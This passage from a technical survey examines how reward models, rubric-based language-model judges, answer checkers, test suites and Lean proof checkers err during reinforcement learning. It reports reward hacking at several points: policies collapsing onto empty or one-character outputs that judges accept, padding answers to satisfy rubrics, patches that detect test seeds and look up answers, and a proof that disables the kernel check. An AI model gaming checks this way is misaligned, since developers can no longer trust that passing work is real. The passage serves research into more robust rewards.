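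They tested how the peak gold score depends on M using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fit the peak scores closely, although for the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well as the square root of M. The pattern held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. In their theory, noisy labels lead to the same limit but require more comparisons to reach it. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the formula still needs to be tested in full reinforcement learning.

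### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | Intended reward | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

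Reward model P ranks all three pairs of answers correctly, while Q gets one wrong. But if the policy has a separate adjustable logit for each answer, training with Q initially raises the average intended reward 20 times as fast, because the policy gradient depends on how far each answer's reward-model score is from the average score.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the earlier result that the expected gradient vanishes when a prompt's rewards have almost no spread. They prove that the gradient also can't recover quickly, because its rate of change is tiny too. The minimum time to gain a given amount of reward scales as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as long.

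One experiment used a strong public reward model as the ground truth and labeled the data for five other reward models with it. It also included a compressed copy of the ground truth that kept every ranking but pushed the scores closer together. All the rewards were put on a common scale, and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters was then trained on each.

The five trained models ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but their scores had three to six times the variance of the compressed copy's. The copy was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the trained models worked better than the ground truth. After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The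 artificial copy contributes to the negative correlation, so that correlation doesn't mean accuracy generally hurts.

Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where true reward under the trained reward models leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In another experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance increased the score it assigned the most, but that model was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depended on the policy, since scores that separate one policy's answers well may barely separate another's.

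Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This fits the strong correlation in *RewardBench 2*. A developer could also multiply model P's scores by 40, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the group's standard deviation. But scaling magnifies the errors in an imperfect model's scores by the same factor.

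### Ensembles and uncertainty

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that a mistake by one of them has less effect. Suppose five models give an off-topic reply scores of 2.0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.6. The mean is 0, the median is −0.5, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −1.0. The last rule is the most cautious because it penalizes disagreement between the models. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the scores of each pair centered near zero. Without it, the median could reflect only differences in where each model's zero lies.

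In one study, ensembles of five reward models resisted overoptimization better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in later training, as we would expect if reward models with the same pretraining share mistakes.

No way of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models removed errors that all the models had learned from the same data. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

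A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In a Gaussian reward model, each answer has a mean score r and a standard deviation s, and the probability of a preference depends on both:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this model, an even split can mean that two answers are equally good or that people differ widely about them. But comparisons alone can't determine the values of r and s, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

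Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to each answer, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 2.

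On one dataset with split votes, the new method raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4% when a DeepSeek model supplied the extra labels. The plain Gaussian model reached 73.2%. But on a benchmark of human preferences, the new method scored 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may therefore come from the DeepSeek model's judgment rather than from better estimates of uncertainty.

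During PPO training, true reward also held up under the new models, but it soon fell under the plain Gaussian model and under a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes. In best-of-n sampling, subtracting a multiple of s from each score improved the choices. This penalty helps when the reward model is uncertain about the answers it overrates, but it does not correct for a flattering answer that every annotator liked.

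## Language models as judges, with and without rubrics

A reward model needs thousands of comparisons to learn what developers want, but a judge can work from a written instruction because it is a language model that can already apply a criterion such as "warns about bleeding". If a developer decides that an assistant should stop giving ibuprofen doses to people on blood thinners, they can add one sentence to the judge's prompt, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons and more training.

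Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used the same list of principles for every task. More recent methods use a separate rubric for each prompt, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Language models often write the rubrics too. For *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues had a model write checklists for 130,000 user instructions. They gave the model several answers of varying quality, then had it list the ways an answer could fail.

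### Scoring an answer with four criteria

Here is a possible rubric for the ibuprofen question, applied to the same two answers. Answer A gives a dose and a bleeding warning, and answer B refers the user to a pharmacist.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | Yes, 4 points | No, 0 points |
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor first | 2 | No, 0 points | Yes, 2 points |
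| Suggests another way to ease the pain | 1 | No, 0 points | No, 0 points |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen | −3 | Yes, 0 points | No, 3 points |
| Score | | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The negative weight marks something undesirable, so an answer earns those points by avoiding it. In the judge prompt printed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the judge has to assess every criterion independently and return only true or false for each. With g_k equal to 1 if the judge decides that criterion k holds, and w_k its weight, Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts as follows:

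$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

If the developer changed the last weight from −3 to −1, A would score 0.5 and B 0.38, so A would win. An empty answer scores 0.3 under the original weights, because it gives no dose.

Three different errors can make such a score wrong:

- The judge varies between readings. It might count "ask a pharmacist" as another way to ease the pain on one reading but not on the next, which would move B between 0.5 and 0.6.
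- The judge applies a criterion wrongly. If it decides that sending the user to a pharmacist implies a bleeding risk, B gets credit for a warning it never gives and scores 0.9.
- The rubric omits or misstates something important. An answer could meet every requirement, add the false claim that eating first removes the bleeding risk, and still score 1.

A better judge can correct the first two errors but not the third.

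### Different readings of the same answer

A judge samples its output, so it can grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so small differences in their scores matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested a judge on 39 tables, each with eight attempts at transcribing it. The judge scored each attempt three times, and all three scores matched exactly for 68.6% of attempts. But it gave the same attempt or attempts the top score all three times for only 41% of the tables.

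Turning off sampling makes a judge's verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's best judge checked whether summaries contradicted their sources, it averaged 79.4% accuracy on a single run and 79.2% with sampling turned off. A majority vote over three runs reached 80.6%.

Storing scores has a similar drawback. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a model to make slides. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each slide on layout, balance of content, styling and polish, all weighted equally. They saved every score so that identical slides would always get the same one, but this also preserves any mistake in the first grading.

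They estimated that each judged part of their reward had noise of about 0.10, and that combining it with other parts, several of them computed by ordinary code, reduced the total noise to about 0.03. This assumes that the judge's errors on different parts are independent, but they may not be, since a good general impression can raise every score. In a test on student essays, Sunkavalli (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026) halved this effect by asking for each score in a separate call.

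Sunkavalli had up to 12 judges score 2,377 essays at least three times. Averaging two readings was enough to make a judge's scores consistent, but more readings did not make them as accurate as a trained human grader's. On essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all the judges' scores correlated similarly with human scores. Updating a judge to a newer version moved its average score by up to 133 points.

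Like any constant added to every reward, a constant difference in harshness between judges cancels out of the GRPO update. But it does shift the training curve, which would jump if the provider made the judge harsher or more lenient during a run, even if the policy had not changed. To detect real exploitation, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. A fixed bias in either judge can't make that gap widen during training.

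### Criteria applied wrongly

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model checking solutions to competition mathematics problems produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. They find that judges more often accept wrong answers than reject correct ones, though some models do the opposite.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the errors of possible training judges on individual rubric criteria. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

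| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These figures are shares of all the criteria, so they are lower than the error rates used to compute Youden's J. For example, if the answers really met 30% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have credited 15% of the unmet criteria and rejected 23% of the met ones, which gives a J of 0.63.

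The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' grades about as well as the panel's members did. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent errors in the table may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

Judges do much worse on criteria that are hard to decide. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected criteria on which four models had disagreed and tested 12 judges on the hardest ones. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it ranged from 0.11 to 0.70. The top scorer, OpenAI's o3, had helped set the reference labels, which probably raised its score.

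On an easier set, the strongest judges reached about 90%. Both sets exclude every criterion on which the four models agreed immediately, so error rates on ordinary criteria should be lower.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used language models to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, like the bleeding risk in answer B. In the other 29%, it accepted something related but not specific enough. The weaker of two training judges made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help with either judge.

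Some judges accept answers with no content. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a high score on a criterion "vacuous credit" when the required information or action is missing. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted replies with no content about 81% of the time on average, compared with 6% for an early OpenAI reasoning model. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting such replies.

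### Nine judges, about two votes

Asking several judges should help if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

The value of a panel depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. For k judges, the number of effective votes is:

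$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, and the most closely correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. On RewardBench, the nine judges were worth only 1.99 independent votes. The best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 92.7% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks.

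All of these tasks allowed only a few verdicts, so the figure could differ for judges grading long answers. If the same correlation held for Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, its three members would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. The panel could also share errors with the judge it is supposed to check.

### Training a policy against a judge

A policy trained against a judge can learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, and error rates on a fixed set of answers don't measure this. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on mathematics problems with a judge that gave only pass or fail. In five of them, the policy collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs that the judge accepted. The runs differed in their random seeds, so the collapse probably depended on whether the policy happened to find such an output. Retraining the judge on inputs it had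 wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

Grading longer answers with rubrics can go wrong more gradually. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three members of a panel rejected it.

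| Training judge | Subject | Share of newly credited criteria that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Strong | Medical | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The share of wrong credits could rise even if the policy were not getting better at fooling the judge, because fewer of its new credits are deserved once it has made the easy improvements. But results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that the medical answers did get worse. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Each setup had only one run, although larger policies trained with the weak medical judge showed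 a similar rise in wrong credits.

A judge's mistakes don't always stop a policy from improving. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and had judges predict whether each program would pass its tests. The model scored 0.487 before training. Its best score was 0.900 when the reward came from running the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge result comes from a single run.

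Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained with reasoning models as judges and produced outputs that also misled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. One of these policies won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by language models.

### When the rubric is wrong

Even with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made the medical answers worse in ways the rubrics did not cover. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared answers without them.

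On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They also became 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The model could therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it was false.

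The comparison without rubrics also favored certain answers, because its instructions told the judges to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. The strong judge still helped, since overall quality fell less than half as much as it did with the weak one.

Viswanathan and colleagues had a similar problem in early experiments, when some of their models wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They changed every prompt's checklist, rather than the judge, to require that the answer address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

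Rubrics also work better when their writer has a reference answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 when the rubric writer had no reference. Another study found that incomplete rubrics lowered performance gradually, while reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

### Checklists against reward models

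A judge that predicts preferences less accurately than a reward model can still train a better policy. Viswanathan and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to grade two answers to each instruction, one checklist item at a time. They averaged 25 scores for each item and used code to help check items such as word counts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on the pairs whose scores differed most. For comparison, they repeated the process with two specialized reward models, and with the same judge but no checklist.

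| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Skywork reward model | About 76 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | About 76 | 83.5 |
| Judge without checklists | 75.2 | 76.1 |

Both benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge with checklists was less accurate on RewardBench than the specialized reward models, but it was the only source of feedback that improved the model being trained on all five benchmarks in the study. The judge without checklists made that model worse on both benchmarks in the table. Both judges were the same model with nearly the same prompt, so the improvement came from the checklists, not from a more capable judge.

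The advantage may be specific to following instructions. On AlpacaEval, which tests more general requests, the Skywork reward model produced a clearly better policy. InFoBench also grades answers against lists of requirements, so it favors a model trained on checklists. The gain was much smaller on IFEval, which checks answers with code.

DPO also gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge, because the judge graded a fixed set of answers before training began. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the policy could keep trying new answers and learning from the judge's mistakes.

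## Programs that check answers, code and proofs

Developers of reasoning models turned to ordinary code for rewards partly because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model or a judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, DeepSeek-R1's developers chose rule-based rewards because they are harder to exploit. Tulu 3 had named this approach a little earlier, and its checks also take little compute and need no human labels. Later audits found errors in answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers. Before those audits, some researchers had come to see such rewards as almost exact. Srivastava and Aggarwal, in a survey that Gupta and Joshi cite, argued that these rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

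### Answer checkers

An answer checker compares the end of a solution with a reference answer. Suppose a trigonometry problem asks for an angle, the reference is π/4, and the model's solution ends with 45°. The checker works in three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a marker that the prompt told the model to use.
2. It normalizes the answer, for instance by removing spaces and units and writing all fractions the same way.
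3. It compares the result with the reference, first as text and then, in some checkers, as a number or an algebraic expression.

45 degrees and π/4 radians are the same angle, but a checker that doesn't convert degrees to radians compares 45 with π/4 and rejects the correct answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found this mistake in a widely used checker.

The comparison step can also accept a wrong answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that allows numerical differences of up to one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000. In 1,287 tests with answers that were off by one, the checker accepted every answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when the reference was smaller.

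No single comparison rule suits every question. *AutoVerifier* (2026) notes that whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question and the scoring criterion. For example, 0.33 is acceptable for 1/3 if the question asks for two decimal places, but not if it asks for an exact fraction.

Huang and colleagues measured these errors on answers written by models. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected two solutions to each question, and used GPT-4o to label whether each final answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (kappa of 0.93).

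Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. On solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, three rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics, so they accepted almost nothing wrong. Their recall was lower:

| Checker | Average recall, four mathematics sets | Recall, hardest of the four | Recall, general science |
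|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly text matching) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

If half the answers were right, Math-Verify's precision and recall on the hardest mathematics set would give a Youden's J of about 0.87. On general science questions, J would be below 0.6 for all three checkers.

The checkers' recall also fell when stronger models wrote the solutions. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the harder questions, and the checkers misjudge answers to those questions more often. A rule-based checker may therefore become less accurate during training simply because the policy improves.

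Xin looked for the causes by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection is then a mistake, so nobody has to judge the answers.

| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules descended from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
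| Math-Verify, default settings for LaTeX | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation (74%) |

Most of these failures have little to do with mathematics. For example, Math-Verify rejected a correct 1/2 because a full stop followed it. The second checker in the table never rejected a right answer it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A training program would probably score those as wrong too.

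These percentages don't estimate how often the checkers fail in training, because models use some formats more often than others. Xin also scored each configuration only on the formats it is supposed to handle, so the four rows don't cover exactly the same rewrites. Excluding 2,000 reference answers that Xin made up to cover rare formats narrows the range to 57.5–88.3%. Math-Verify's average recall of 0.93 on real solutions suggests that models mostly write answers in forms it can read.

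Some alarming figures give the share of rejected answers that were correct, which can be much higher than the share of correct answers that were rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. A checker that accepts no wrong answers and rejects only 14% of correct ones would produce the same figure if about 82% of the policy's answers were correct.

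Wrong rejections also tend to affect several rollouts for the same prompt. In one study, the correlation between rejections within a group of eight was 0.53, although Gupta and Joshi note that shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a checker can't parse the correct answer in any of the forms the policy uses, every rollout gets 0 and GRPO gets no learning signal from the group.

### Rechecking rejected answers with a language model

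Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck only the answers these checkers rejected. This raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision at about 98%.

They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training. The table gives the best result from each run.

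| Who reviewed Math-Verify's rejections | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 55.0 |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 57.3 |
| The same model after fine-tuning as a checker | 55.6 |
| A checker that another group had trained | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning had improved the DeepSeek model's checking on a fixed set of answers, raising precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training steps, the reward it gave the policy rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of that policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long, meaningless text.

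The original DeepSeek model could also be fooled. In separate tests, it accepted empty symbols as answers 23.6% of the time, but the policy never exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to find the trick, so a stronger one might have found it.

xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter checker that gives its verdict without reasoning first, did much better, accepting no more than 1.1% of the fake answers in any of six categories. During training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that a fake answer can steer a checker's written reasoning, which xVerify doesn't produce.

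Checkers also need to know the subject, for instance that sodium chloride and NaCl are the same substance. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models as checkers on 3,989 expert-labeled solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The largest version of xVerify was right 96.5% of the time in chemistry and 89.1% overall. If the four subjects count equally, these figures and its physics and biology results imply only about 79% in mathematics. Models trained as checkers were generally more accurate than general-purpose models, which recognized more of the valid ways of writing an answer but also accepted more wrong answers.

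### Test suites

A test suite checks code by running it. In SWE-bench Verified, a typical example with 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, the model reads an issue describing a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code. A grading program applies the patch, then runs tests for the new behavior and for features that already worked. The patch passes only if every test succeeds.

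One task was to make the code-analysis tool pylint show type hints in the diagrams it generates. The project's own fix added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. A correct patch that uses any other name therefore fails. In another task, about SSL settings in the web framework Django, a patch passed even though it applied the settings only to the exact file names in the tests.

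Researchers first measured such gaps on benchmarks of short Python functions. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval 80-fold in 2023, pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. In a more recent study of the MBPP benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended suite was often too strict.

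OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation, as in the pylint task.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention.
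- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

This error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because a strong model is more likely to fail tasks with flawed tests. But the audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed.

A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the project's original fix from pretraining. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, and named the Django version that introduced the parameter. Training on such a task would reward memory over programming skill.

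OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Many tests were again too strict, but some covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, low coverage was the problem human reviewers chose most often.

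Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured wrong acceptances on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by asking language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then compared the behavior of each patch that passed with that of the project's own fix, the reference patch, on new inputs.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch unlike the reference | Tasks where the difference showed on a case in the issue |
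|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because a patch can differ from the reference on other inputs and still be a valid solution. The last row is closest to reinforcement learning, where the policy doesn't see the reference. The comparison with the reference was also necessary because, when Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the reference, about 31% of the patches it offered as exploits were actually the correct fix.

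An attack shows what a test suite would accept, but training depends on what the policy actually writes, so Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue. A language model judged about a third of those, or 6.9% of all the patches, to be wrong fixes. Further reviews by models put the share of wrong fixes among all the patches between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts. One of the wrong patches detected the random seeds that the tests used and looked up the answers in a built-in table.

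### New tests and unstable ones

Tests added to block wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran them on the reference patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behavior.

Having a judge review the tests did not solve this. In one run, going by the judge's verdicts, 7 of 8 faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's later procedure kept a test only if the reference passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding model's training data.

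*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) looks for gaps in a checker before training by fuzzing, which means feeding the checker many deliberately awkward answers. One toy code checker, which accepted any program that printed the expected text, let through 55% of wrong programs. Requiring the program to return the right value cut this to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

We can't infer much about real checkers from these rates, because Ray added the bugs on purpose. A test of Math-Verify is more informative. Math-Verify accepted all ten solutions in which the right number appeared somewhere in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Ray counts these acceptances as errors, but a developer who doesn't require a marked answer might not.

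The same patch can also pass on one computer and fail on another. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Rajan left out one of the first 50 tasks because its reference patch did not pass. Rajan also repeated the actions from 147 successful runs on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 142 passed again. The other five may have failed because the tests were unstable or because the actions were not repeated exactly.

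Among the errors in rewards for code, those from unstable tests are the closest to random, and rerunning the tests can expose them. A busy computer may also push any program over its time limit, but slow programs fail this way more often than fast ones, so the policy can learn to avoid the error by writing faster code.

### Proof checkers

In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test suite offers, but it covers only the formal statement, which a person or a model has to translate from ordinary mathematics.

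Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every x between 0 and 10. If the translator leaves out the condition on x, the formal statement is false, because x = −1 gives −2. Lean will then reject a correct proof of the original problem. If the translator instead reverses both inequality signs, the statement covers only numbers both below 0 and above 10. No such numbers exist, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about them, even that x + 1/x is at least 1,000.

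Both kinds of error occur in published benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, 398 of them with a mechanical proof. The flaws included vacuously true statements, unprovable statements, and loopholes in the software around Lean. Rajan found one such loophole in a Terminal-Bench task, where a wrong proof passed because it first disabled the kernel's check.

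Translation errors matter even more when a program translates each answer during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns a model's answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, well below that of simple answer matching, presumably because it sometimes proved a statement that did not match the question.

### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

A wrong reference answer, or label, does not necessarily make the reward wrong. Majority-vote training is a clear example because it has no answer key. The policy writes many rollouts for each question, and the training program uses their most common final answer as the label.

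Suppose the right answer is 42, and ten rollouts end in 17, 17, 42 and seven other wrong answers, all different. The label is 17, the most common answer. The two rollouts that end in 17 should have got 0 but get a reward of 1, and the one that ends in 42 gets 0 instead of 1. The other seven correctly get 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. If the comparison is reliable, a right label always gives a right reward, so the wrong rewards must have come from the 63% of questions with wrong labels. About 13% of the rewards on those questions were wrong.

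The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal, because most of those rewards are zeros for answers that obviously differed from the majority answer. On a question with a wrong label, every rollout that earns a 1 is wrong, so J is negative and the update favors the wrong answer. As more rollouts give that answer, more of the rewards are wrong. In another majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

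A wrong entry in an ordinary answer key may do less damage, unless it is a mistake that the policy also tends to make.

Researchers can also mistake right labels for wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these, 16.4% were right but had been marked wrong because the original answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

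### Which errors are more common

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. A checker has one reference answer and a limited set of rules for recognizing other ways to write it, so it usually rejects correct answers in forms that its developers did not foresee. Test suites err mostly by accepting incorrect programs, because they run each program on a limited set of inputs and usually miss unforeseen bugs.

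There are exceptions in both directions. Xin found one in a loose numerical tolerance. Gupta and Joshi describe another in a logic benchmark where models had to find the rule that explained a set of examples. The checker tested only whether the rule labeled each example correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Tests can also reject correct code when they copy the details of one implementation, as in the pylint task, or when a language model writes them without running them on a correct solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it.

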